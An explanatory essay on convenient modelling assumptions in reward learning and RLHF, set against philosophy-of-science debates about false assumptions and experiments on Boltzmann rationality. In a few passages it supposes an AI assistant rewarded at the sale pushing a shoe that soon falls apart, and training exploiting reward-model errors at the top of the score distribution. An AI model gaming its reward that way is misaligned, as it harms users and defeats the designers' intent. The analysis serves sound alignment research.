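# Convenient modelling assumptions in AI alignment and what they hide

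## How are AI systems taught goals from human behaviour, and where do convenient assumptions enter?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for giving an AI system a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a scoring rule, such as answering helpfully or driving considerately. Researchers record what people do, or which of two results people prefer, and infer a numerical score from the records. They then train the system to achieve a high score.

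Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires a theory of how the two are related. Researchers use simple theories, largely because a computer can finish the calculations they lead to. Such choices are tractability assumptions, which people adopt because the problem would be hard or impossible to solve without them. Four recur across the field. They concern how people choose, what form a goal takes, how far training may move a system from a trusted starting point, and how far into the future the consequences of its actions count.

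### The working parts

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system is trained by trying actions and receiving scores. For example, an assistant might advise a shopper who wants running shoes. The state is all the information the assistant has at a given moment, here the conversation so far and the shop's catalogue. An action is what it does next, such as asking about budget or recommending a shoe. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the shopper has mentioned sore knees, the policy might give a probability of 0.7 to recommending the cushioned shoe and 0.3 to asking another question.

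A reward is a number attached to what happens at a step, and a reward function is the rule that assigns it. The return is the sum of the rewards. Suppose the assistant asks a tiresome question (reward −1), then gives a useful comparison (+2), and then the shopper buys a shoe that fits (+5). The return is 6. Many methods also apply a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step before it. With γ = 0.9, the return for the same conversation is −1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.85.

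An episode is a bounded stretch of interaction over which training adds up the reward, in this case a single conversation. The horizon is how far ahead consequences count. Here it is three steps, so the return is still 6 even if the sole comes off two months later.

Language models also fit this scheme. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), each response is an episode and each action is one token, a word or part of one. The state is the prompt plus the response so far. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) sets the horizon at the largest number of tokens the model may produce. The environment is then trivial, because each step just appends a token to the text. It would not be trivial in a live conversation, where the next state would depend on the human's reply, so the paper restricts its analysis to single responses with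 checkable answers.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the aim is to infer the reward function from observed behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and began by characterising every reward function that would make it so. There are always many such functions, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal.

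Researchers restrict the form of the reward to reduce the number of candidates. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats an expert, such as a driver, as someone trying to maximise a linear combination of known features, which are measured properties of an outcome. For the shoes, the features might be cushioning, weight and price. The reward would then be w₁ × cushioning + w₂ × weight + w₃ × price, and learning what the shopper wants would mean finding w₁, w₂ and w₃.

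Strict optimality causes trouble as soon as the records come from a real person. A shopper who picks the cushioned shoe on 73 visits out of 100 and the cheap one on the other 27 is not maximising any fixed reward, unless the two shoes are exactly tied. The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, a model in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ_b exp(β V(b))

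V(a) is the value of option a to the person, and the sum runs over all available options. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If the cushioned shoe is worth 2 and the cheap one 1, the person picks the cushioned shoe 50 per cent of the time when β = 0, 73 per cent when β = 1, and 95 per cent when β = 3. A separate empirical literature studies how well this describes actual people.

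Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give one derivation of the formula in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. In this derivation, a random error is added to each option's true value, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the errors are drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the choice probabilities take exactly this exponential form.

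IRL uses the formula backwards. Given the 73 and the 27, the best estimate of β times the difference in value is ln(73/27), which is about 1. The data determine only that product. A careful shopper with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can produce the same data, so the modeller has to set β or the scale of the values by convention. With many recorded choices, a computer adjusts the weights to maximise the probability the formula gives to the whole record, a procedure called maximum likelihood. Zeng and colleagues point out that this assumes a complete list of the options the person had. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the inferred reward.

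### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can recognise some behaviours that they cannot demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. The researchers asked contractors to watch pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and say which they preferred. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this work was enough for the system to learn most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games they tried. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand.

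This is the origin of present-day reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After collecting comparisons, the engineers fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each result a score. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality for two options:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the two scores matters, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts who will win. The formula contains no β because β is usually set to 1, and the scale of the scores adjusts to compensate. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10 per cent chance that the person had answered at random, since people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other.

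*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to text. Labellers chose the best of four continuations, so the many-option form of the formula applied. On stylistic tasks, people preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 such choices to text from the original model 86 per cent of the time.

The last step trains the policy on the fitted reward model, and here a further term comes in. Writing x for a prompt and y for a response, training looks for the policy π that maximises

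E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π, π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for departing from π_ref. Many papers also call this coefficient β, but it is unrelated to the person's rationality. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a λ of 0.05, or 0.0325 with the larger reward models.

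KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Suppose the reference policy recommends the cushioned shoe half the time and the cheap one half the time, while the trained policy recommends the cushioned shoe 90 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so the order matters. If the reward is 1 for the cushioned shoe and 0 for the cheap one, the objective trades reward against divergence as follows.

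| Chance of recommending the cushioned shoe | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective, λ = 0.1 | Objective, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

Always recommending the cushioned shoe scores best of the three under the light penalty, but worse than not training at all under the heavy one.

Ziegler and colleagues intended the penalty to preserve some variety in the output. They also wanted it to keep the policy's text roughly similar to what the labellers had judged, because the reward model's scores are meaningful only for text of roughly that kind. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, because it was meant to keep the prose coherent and on topic while the labellers judged style.

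### Where convenience enters

The Boltzmann formula lets a computer infer a reward from behaviour. It assigns each recorded choice a probability that depends on the reward, so the computer can adjust the reward to make those choices more probable.

Assuming that a reward is a weighted sum of features makes the search for it computable, because the search covers only a short list of weights instead of all possible functions of the world. RLHF loosened this assumption but did not entirely drop it. Christiano and colleagues fitted neural networks without hand-made features in their Atari games. The reward model of Ziegler and colleagues still computes its score as a weighted sum of features, but it takes those features from the language model's final internal representation, which the network has learned for itself.

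The KL penalty measures how far a model moves from a trusted system. Researchers can estimate it from the probabilities the two models assign to a sampled response, without further human judgement. The penalty also gives the optimal policy a closed-form expression, which later methods use.

The fixed horizon makes the return computable, because the rewards can be added up once the episode ends. In practice, episodes are short. Ziegler and colleagues treated one prompt and one response as a complete episode, with γ = 1, and responses in the style tasks were 24 tokens long. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used the same setup, in which the model answered a customer's prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the episode ended.

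These assumptions rest on a more general one, called realizability, which is that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states it for RLHF: there is some reward function whose score differences, put through the Bradley–Terry formula, give the correct preference probability for every prompt and every pair of responses. In IRL with features, it means that some setting of the weights describes the person. If the shopper chooses by colour and the catalogue records only cushioning, weight and price, no setting of the weights describes the shopper. The learner will still return three weights, and more data will reduce its uncertainty about them, but they will only be the best fit among wrong descriptions. This mismatch between the model a method assumes and the process that produced the data is called misspecification.

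### The pipeline in 2026

Raheja and Pochhi still describe RLHF as the canonical approach to aligning language models, in three stages: imitation of good demonstrations, a reward model fitted to comparisons, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its formula includes both the Bradley–Terry model and the KL penalty, so it changes the engineering more than the assumptions.

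The source of the reward has changed most. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer, so the reward doesn't require a model of human choice. Zeng and colleagues describe the scoring rule in one reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. A response earned 1 point for correct formatting and lost 1 for bad formatting. A right answer earned 2, a wrong one lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2. Rules like these leave out a lot. The version of DeepSeek-R1 trained only on rule-based rewards mixed languages in its answers, and its developers added later stages with demonstrations and preferences to repair its writing.

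Developers increasingly use rubrics to score work that no program can check. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that another AI model marks as met or not met. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical, legal and financial questions. For the medical questions, the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that a response meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. A shopping rubric might give 5 for staying within budget, 3 for asking about injuries and −4 for inventing a discount. A response that stays within budget, asks nothing and invents a discount would then score (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. Rubrics thus make the reward an explicit weighted sum of features again, after neural reward models had made that form less visible, and the features are now criteria written in ordinary language.

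Part of the appeal is cost. After seeing their results, Plesner and colleagues singled out one open-weight judge that delivered, on average, 95 per cent of the improvement from the best judge tested in each setting. Its grading cost 98.8 per cent less than that of the frontier models they used as a reference.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on one of the larger open-weight models, describes dropping the conventional reward model that outputs a single score. For hard-to-check tasks, the developers use rubrics and have the model judge its own outputs during training, with reinforcement learning also improving its judging. They report needing only a small set of human annotations.

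The KL penalty has become optional. Clay and colleagues include it in the objective they present as standard, while Plesner and colleagues trained with no effective penalty. In *DeepSeek-V4*, KL divergence is the objective of one training stage rather than a penalty. After training more than ten specialist models, the developers train a single model to minimise a weighted sum of its KL divergences from all of them.

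Reinforcement learning episodes have become longer. Clay and colleagues note that optimising over a conversation of many turns could easily involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the best-known successes of earlier reinforcement learning. The infrastructure behind *DeepSeek-V4* supports reinforcement learning on sequences of a million tokens. However, the reward still covers nothing after the last token of an episode.

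## When is a false assumption acceptable in a model?

None of the four assumptions is true. People do not choose by an exponential formula, and consequences do not stop when an episode ends. Pointing out that an assumption is false is a weak objection by itself, because every model leaves something out. A physicist can ignore friction and still predict fairly well a steel ball's speed at the bottom of a ramp. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about which false assumptions are acceptable and why. Much of the argument has been about economics, where standard theories assume perfect competition and perfect information.

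### From Friedman to tractability assumptions

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of unrealistic assumptions in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966), first published in 1953. He argued that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic, only good enough approximations for the purpose in hand, and that the only way to find out whether they are good enough is to see how well the theory predicts. A fully realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Economists leave out eye colour and keep costs because costs make more difference to what businesses do, and Friedman thought that only a comparison of predictions could establish that. Some critics had asked businesspeople how they made decisions and found that they did not calculate as the theory assumed. In Friedman's view, this showed very little unless the critics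 could offer a theory that predicted better.

The philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish several kinds of assumption. An economist who writes "assume no foreign trade" may mean that trade has too little effect on the result to matter. Musgrave called this a negligibility assumption, and it can be true of a country that trades a good deal. The economist may instead mean that the theory applies only to countries with hardly any trade, which is a domain assumption. Or the assumption may be heuristic, made only to keep the reasoning simple while the economist develops the theory.

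In *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, Uskali Mäki (2000) revised the scheme, recasting domain assumptions as applicability assumptions and heuristic ones as early-step assumptions, which the modeller expects to relax later. In a later paper, *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, he stressed that whether a factor is negligible depends on the model's purpose. Ignoring trade might be harmless when predicting American inflation as accurately as central bankers require, but harmful when predicting Finnish inflation that accurately. In *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, Mäki (2020) also offered a more charitable reading of Friedman, whose essay in places describes a good theory as one that picks out the important forces. On this reading, Friedman was making negligibility claims, which can be true or false.

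In *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, Frank Hindriks (2006) added tractability assumptions, which make a problem solvable, to that typology. Whether an assumption makes a problem solvable has no bearing on whether it is close to the truth. Hindriks held that such assumptions are not even approximately true, so a realist, who wants theories to describe the world as well as predict it, should want to relax them.

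*Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions* (Hindriks 2005) shows how a convenient assumption can distort a result. Robert Solow's 1957 method for measuring productivity growth required marginal cost, the cost of the latest unit produced, which statistical agencies do not record. Under perfect competition marginal cost equals price, so Solow assumed perfect competition and used prices. Productivity measured this way rose in booms and fell in recessions. Robert Hall later dropped the assumption and concluded that the pattern was at least partly an artefact, because firms with market power charge more than marginal cost. Hall's method relied on another convenient assumption, that productivity growth was constant apart from random variation. Werner Roeger then found a method that did not need it. Hindriks thinks economists typically make progress this way.

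Like Solow, a modeller doing reward learning has one equation with two unknowns until they assume a fixed value for β, the shopper's reliability. If the shopper is more careless in the evening, the inferred preferences will be weaker then, even though only the shopper's attention has changed.

Mäki does not accept that an assumption should be relaxed just because it was made for tractability. It should be relaxed only if the omitted factor matters, and a factor left out for convenience may turn out to be negligible. I find this view more persuasive, but it doesn't help a modeller whose only defence of an assumption is convenience. Mäki also holds that a true claim about tractability cannot justify a false assumption, because it describes researchers' tools and problems, whereas claims of negligibility and applicability describe the thing being modelled.

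The categories also make it easier to notice when the justification for an assumption has changed. Musgrave conjectured that, under criticism, people may defend an assumption first as a negligibility claim, then as a domain claim, and finally as a mere heuristic, without anyone noticing. *The Price of Virtue*, Béatrice Cherrier's historical survey of tractability in economics, describes something similar happening to whole fields. Economists adopt an assumption as a stopgap, colleagues build on it, and it becomes a convention that is hard to abandon, a situation Cherrier calls a tractability trap.

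### Reaching the same result from different falsehoods

One way to test a false assumption is to replace it with a truer one and see whether the result changes. This is not always possible. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins thought that a population model with no simplifications might need a hundred simultaneous partial differential equations, and that nobody could make sense of the answer. His alternative, called robustness analysis, was to build several models with the same realistic core and different simplifications. If they all lead to the same result, it probably comes from the core.

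*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) argues that economists spend so much effort deriving known results from slightly different assumptions because this tests whether the results depend on particular false ones. If a result disappears when one false assumption replaces another, it was probably an artefact of the first. If it survives, confidence in it should rise, provided that the models do not tend to be wrong together.

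That proviso is hard to meet. Margherita Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that the kind of independence the argument needs is unattainable, and that even a repaired version fails in most cases, if not all. A reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts the criticism but argues that agreement between models can still raise confidence a little at a time, although high confidence would require showing independence for every false assumption. Cherrier reports a further, practical doubt raised by Chiara Lisciandra, who found that in one family of trade models an assumption about transport costs could not be relaxed without changing the structure of the whole model.

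Gareth Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a matchmade in heaven?*, concludes that robustness analysis suits only some tractability assumptions. Newton calculated each planet's orbit as if no other planet existed, because the mathematics for several planets came only after his death. Everyone knows the better assumption in this case, so the right test is to add the other planets. Showing that the result also holds under a different false assumption about them would prove little. Robustness analysis is useful where several versions of an assumption are equally defensible and no single one is correct. In an example Fuller takes from James Woodward, economists' models of how much people care about one another depend on parameters that probably vary between people and situations, and no theory predicts how.

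### The four assumptions of reward learning

Boltzmann rationality looks much like Woodward's example. A researcher could defend it as negligibly false, meaning that people depart from the formula too little to spoil the inferred reward. That claim needs evidence about how people behave, but the usual reason for adopting the formula is that it makes computation tractable. Deriving the formula from random errors does not show that the departures are small, because the derivation assumes that the errors follow one particular distribution.

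No one knows the true formula for human choice, so robustness analysis is a reasonable test. For the shopper who chose the cushioned shoe on 73 visits out of 100, the formula with β = 1 gives a difference in value of 0.99. If the shopper picks at random on a tenth of visits, as Christiano and colleagues allowed for their contractors, the estimate becomes 1.13. Replacing the Gumbel errors with normally distributed ones changes the scale, but the cushioned shoe still has the higher estimated value. The ranking is therefore robust across these models, though the exact size of the difference depends on which one is used.

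However, all of these models assume that choices reflect value. Suppose the shop displayed the cushioned shoe first on 73 visits, and the shopper always took the first shoe on display. The record would be the same, but we could not tell from it which shoe the shopper valued more. Checking whether the models agree would not have exposed this mistake, because they all make it.

A weighted sum of features is more likely to be accurate within a specific domain. If an exam board awards marks by adding up points for listed criteria, the mark is a weighted sum. For a driver's or shopper's choices, the assumption is defensible only if the missing features matter little or usually accompany features on the list. For instance, a catalogue might omit durability, but price might predict it fairly well. When someone knows which feature is missing, they can add it. Often nobody knows, and modellers keep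 the short list of weights because it makes the search feasible.

The KL penalty is a design choice, but it rests on an assumption that can be false, namely that a model with a small divergence from a trusted one will behave acceptably. Ziegler and colleagues in effect gave an applicability defence, that the penalty keeps the policy's text within the domain where the reward model's scores are meaningful. This is a reasonable argument for having some constraint, but it supports a KL penalty only if a small KL divergence does keep the policy within that domain. The other attractions of KL divergence, that it is easy to estimate and gives a closed-form solution, concern tractability.

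The formula for direct preference optimisation comes from solving the KL-penalised objective and substituting the solution into the Bradley–Terry model. Testing either assumption by changing it means deriving a different method, so Lisciandra's difficulty arises here too.

A fixed horizon is nearly harmless for a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, because nothing that happens after the response ends affects whether the answer is right. Clay and colleagues made an explicit applicability assumption when they restricted their analysis to such cases. Advice to a shopper about shoes falls outside that domain, because the sole may come off two months later. A longer horizon would clearly be a better assumption there, but the resources it requires are an obstacle. Developers can also apply the assumption that a response is a complete episode outside its domain, as Musgrave feared, by carrying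 it over from checkable answers to advice without giving a new reason for it.

### Negligible on average, large at the top

A claim that an error is negligible needs particular care in reward learning. People usually check that the error is small by averaging over many ordinary cases. Training a policy on the learned reward then favors the cases with the highest scores, which are unusual and may have much larger errors.

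Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 candidate responses, and each score is the response's true value plus an error. The true values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors largely cancel out, so their average will typically be within a few hundredths of zero. Anyone using the scores to estimate the average quality of the responses can therefore ignore the errors.

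Now suppose we select the response with the highest score. The variances of true value and error add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the expected top score is 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.58. True value and error have equal variances, so on average each makes up half of the top score. The selected response therefore has an expected error of about 2.3. Only about one response in 90 has an error that large.

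| Number of responses | Expected error of the top scorer | Expected true value of the top scorer | Expected true value of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The chosen response is still far better than a random one, although its score is about twice its true value and a better response was usually available. But this example is mild, because the errors are no more spread out than the true values. If the errors' standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the top scorer out of 1,000 would have an expected error of 5.8 and an expected true value of only 1.45. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, the top scorer's true value can even fall back towards the average as the number of candidates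 grows.

In every row of the table, the expected error of a randomly chosen response is zero, so a check on random responses would be equally reassuring whether the system was about to choose among ten candidates or a million. Missing features cause a similar problem. Price may predict durability well across a whole catalogue, but a system that searches for the highest score will tend to find the expensive shoes that fall apart, if they score highly because the model lacks that feature.

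Friedman wanted theories tested on the class of phenomena they were meant to explain. If the purpose of a reward model is to guide training, that class includes the responses that training will produce. Accuracy on the labellers' ordinary comparisons is only indirect evidence about those responses. Friedman's test, properly applied, would therefore reveal when a reward model is accurate on the comparisons but inaccurate on the responses.

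### Problems that are hard even in the easy case

Much theoretical work on alignment studies situations simpler than any real one, such as those with a person who never makes mistakes or a machine with unlimited computing power. Theorists argue, with good reason, that the results are still relevant to real people and machines because these simplifications make the problem easier. Nobody should expect to solve a problem in practice if it cannot be solved even with these advantages.

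The reply is valid when relaxing the assumption only adds cases. A method that works for every kind of shopper must work for the Boltzmann-rational ones, so if no method works for them, no method works for everyone. For example, Ng and Russell observed that in inverse reinforcement learning, many reward functions fit a person's behaviour even if the learner knows that the behaviour is optimal. A learner who is unsure whether it is optimal has to consider all of those functions and possibly more.

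A positive guarantee does not automatically carry over to cases where its assumptions are false. A proof that some method recovers the preferences of every Boltzmann-rational shopper does not cover even a nearly Boltzmann-rational one, unless a further theorem limits how much the inferred reward can change when the model of behaviour is slightly wrong. The proof is still useful because it lists conditions that someone can check, and if the method fails in practice, at least one of them must not have held.

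The theorists' reply also depends on the assumption really being favourable, which is easy to misjudge. A perfectly rational shopper can be harder to learn from than a fallible one. The perfect shopper takes the cushioned shoe every time, whether it is slightly better or much better, so a thousand choices between the two shoes show only which one is preferred. From the fallible shopper's 73 to 27 split, a modeller who has fixed β can also work out how large the difference is. A proof that nobody can learn the strength of a preference from a perfect chooser's picks between two shoes would be correct, but it would not apply to Boltzmann-rational choosers, who are not a special case of perfect ones.

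Assuming a short horizon can mislead in a similar way. An assistant that earns its reward at the moment of sale may push a shoe that falls apart within a month. The problem may shrink over a longer horizon, because a reward that counted the next two months would include the shopper's complaint and the refund. Unlimited computing power helps both the designer look for a safe scoring rule and the system look for flaws in it, so a rule that fails against an unlimited search might withstand a limited one.

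## How well does Boltzmann rationality describe people?

Psychologists and economists used the Boltzmann formula for decades before AI researchers adopted it. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choice. If it holds, each option can be given a positive number, its desirability, and the probability that a person picks an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the available options. Setting desirability equal to the exponential of reward gives the formula that roboticists use, as Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More*. Luce's axiom is attractive because it needs only one number per option. A shop with 20 shoes could offer more than a million different selections, and 20 desirability values would fix the choice probabilities for all of them.

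Under the derivation from Gumbel errors, a larger β means smaller random errors in a person's valuations. The model is also easy to fit. Its probabilities change smoothly as the reward changes, so a computer can improve a guess in small steps. For one-off choices valued by a weighted sum of features, those steps lead to the best fit rather than stopping at a worse one.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached the same formula in 2008 through maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They wanted a probability distribution over behaviours that matched the average features of the demonstrations and otherwise assumed as little as possible, meaning that it had the highest entropy. In that distribution, a behaviour's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists this justification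 alongside one from bounded rationality, in which people spend energy to find out which option is best. The maximum-entropy argument suits a modeller who knows only the averages. Psychologists know much more than that about how people choose, so the argument is a weak reason to think that the formula describes them.

The formula also applies to many kinds of human feedback. In 2020 Jeon, Milli and Dragan showed that comparisons, corrections and pressing a robot's stop button can all be modelled as Boltzmann choices, so a robot can combine them in one calculation.

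### What the formula assumes about mistakes

Under the formula, mistakes are random, so yesterday's mistake makes today's no more likely. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. At β = 1, a shopper takes the worse of two shoes 27 per cent of the time if it is worse by 1, 5 per cent of the time if it is worse by 3, and about once in 22,000 visits if it is worse by 10. Adding an option does not change the odds between the others, because the ratio

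P(a) / P(b) = exp(β (V(a) − V(b)))

contains nothing about any third option. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The formula also never gives the worse of two options more than a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, whatever the value of β. If people in some situation mostly choose what is worse for them, a modeller who fits the formula will conclude that they prefer it.

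### Near-identical options

Suppose a shopper likes the cushioned shoe and the cheap shoe equally and buys each half the time. The shop then adds two more versions of the cushioned shoe that differ only in lace colour, which the shopper doesn't care about. There are now four equally good options, so the Boltzmann formula gives the cheap shoe a 25 per cent chance. But the new laces are very unlikely to make this shopper buy the cheap shoe half as often.

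Bobu and colleagues tried a version of this on 80 people recruited online. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a path to the goal. One group could go left or right by equally short paths, and 47.5 per cent went left. (A third path, through the obstacle, was included to identify people who had not read the instructions.) Another group saw the same grid with two extra right-hand paths of the same length. Given the first group's choices, the Boltzmann formula predicts that 23 per cent of the second group will go left, but 41 per cent did.

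The researchers' repair, which they call LESS, divides each option's exponentiated reward by the amount of similar competition it faces:

P(a) ∝ exp(R(a)) / Σ_b s(a, b)

Here s(a, b) measures how similar the features of a and b are. Three near-identical paths then each count as a third of a path, and the prediction for the left path stays at 47.5 per cent. The observed 41 per cent differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. The second group had only 37 people, so this result is far from showing that LESS is exactly right. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicts.

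Near-duplicates matter for robots because an arm can move in infinitely many ways, most of them nearly identical to others. Engineers therefore sample a limited number of trajectories to serve as the options. The robot then gives too little weight to demonstrations with many near-copies in the sample, because the Boltzmann formula treats them as improbable, and too much to those with few. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and one task was to keep the mug away from a laptop. For single demonstrations of that task, LESS gave more consistent inferences than the Boltzmann formula across different samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but the two did not differ reliably with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann formula's inferences were more consistent.

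*Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) found that independence of irrelevant alternatives failed to a similar degree on randomly drawn menus and on menus designed to provoke violations. Participants chose which of several foods most resembled a target food, and both kinds of menu used the same hundred items. A further test indicated that the respondents were homogeneous, which counts against the possibility that the violations came from pooling different people who each obeyed the rule. These were judgements of similarity, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences.

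*DeepHalo* (2026) drops the assumption by letting an option's value depend on the rest of the menu. The value is the sum of an intrinsic part, a part for each other option present, a part for each pair of other options, and so on. On a menu of ten, the complete sum has 512 terms per option, compared with one in the Boltzmann formula. Keeping only the intrinsic part and the single-option effects leaves ten. RLHF that compares two responses at a time avoids the duplicates problem, since a pair has no third option.

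### Mistakes that always point the same way

Suppose a stylish shoe gives a shopper +1 in pleasure now and −3 in blisters later, a total of −2, and not buying it is worth 0. The shopper considers only the present, so they compare +1 with 0. With β = 1, they buy the shoe 73 per cent of the time, whereas a Boltzmann-rational shopper who took the blisters into account would buy it 12 per cent of the time.

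An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice over the full outcome infers from the 73 per cent that the total value is +1. If the observer can also tell that the immediate pleasure is worth +1, they will conclude that the blisters have a value of zero. Seeing more purchases only makes the observer more confident in this conclusion, and changing β changes the size of the estimated total value but not its sign.

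A better model of the shopper would not recover the −3 either, because the shopper would behave the same way if the later effect were −30 or +3. But an observer who knew the shopper was short-sighted would learn that the immediate pleasure is worth +1 and stay uncertain about the later effect.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much such errors worsen reward inference. They used simulated people because nobody can assign a real person a bias or look up their true reward. They built 20 small random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The simulated people planned with one of eight distortions, including Boltzmann noise, short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control, each at various strengths. An observer watched up to 30 steps and updated the probability of each reward function.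 The researchers scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and an observer that gave all 64 functions equal probability would score 4.16.

An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality when the person had some other bias could score worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. Using the wrong model did much more damage than the biases themselves did when the observer modelled them correctly. Rough knowledge of the bias was often enough to avoid most of the harm. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did an observer who mistook steep discounting for planning only a few steps ahead.

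When the observer has the correct model of a person, every distortion except loss aversion could make that person easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. A simulated driving task with four possible reward functions shows why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, almost exactly the score for an even guess among four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and otherwise merged. The log loss fell to 0.690, about the score for narrowing four possibilities to two. This benefit depends on knowing how the driver plans, and the simulation gave the observer that information.

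### Options the person never considered

An observer can see which options a person had in an on-screen comparison, but has to guess them for a demonstration or a purchase. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper, larger packet. An observer who assumes that the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

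The researchers simulated such mistakes in four grid worlds with a goal in one corner and lava on some squares. The simulated person demonstrated the best route they knew, but the learner had the wrong list of the routes the person knew. Regret is the reward lost compared with a learner that had the right list, so negative regret means the mistake helped. Each row below averages 24 cases.

| Learner's list compared with the person's | Did the person know the best route? | Mean regret |
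|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Yes | 0.04 |
| Longer | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Longer | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the mistake usually did not change what the learner did. A few cases with high regret, the worst at 24.7, account for the average of 2.059. The most harmful inferences came when the person chose the worst route on the learner's list. If the person knew only routes through lava, and the other routes on the learner's list were shorter and had less lava, the learner inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava.

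Freedman and colleagues also prove that a wrong list causes no loss on average if two conditions hold: the person would choose the same thing from either list, and the two lists are as likely to be swapped between person and observer as not. They suggest erring towards a long list, but two examples are reasons for caution. In the peanut shopper example, the observer's list was too long. In a fifth grid world, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the observer's list also included a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and that small difference caused a loss of 0.67.

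### Tests against real people

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together. The aim of the game is clear, so the Boltzmann model could be tested without inferring a reward. In all three kitchens tested, it predicted the players' next moves no better than random guessing.

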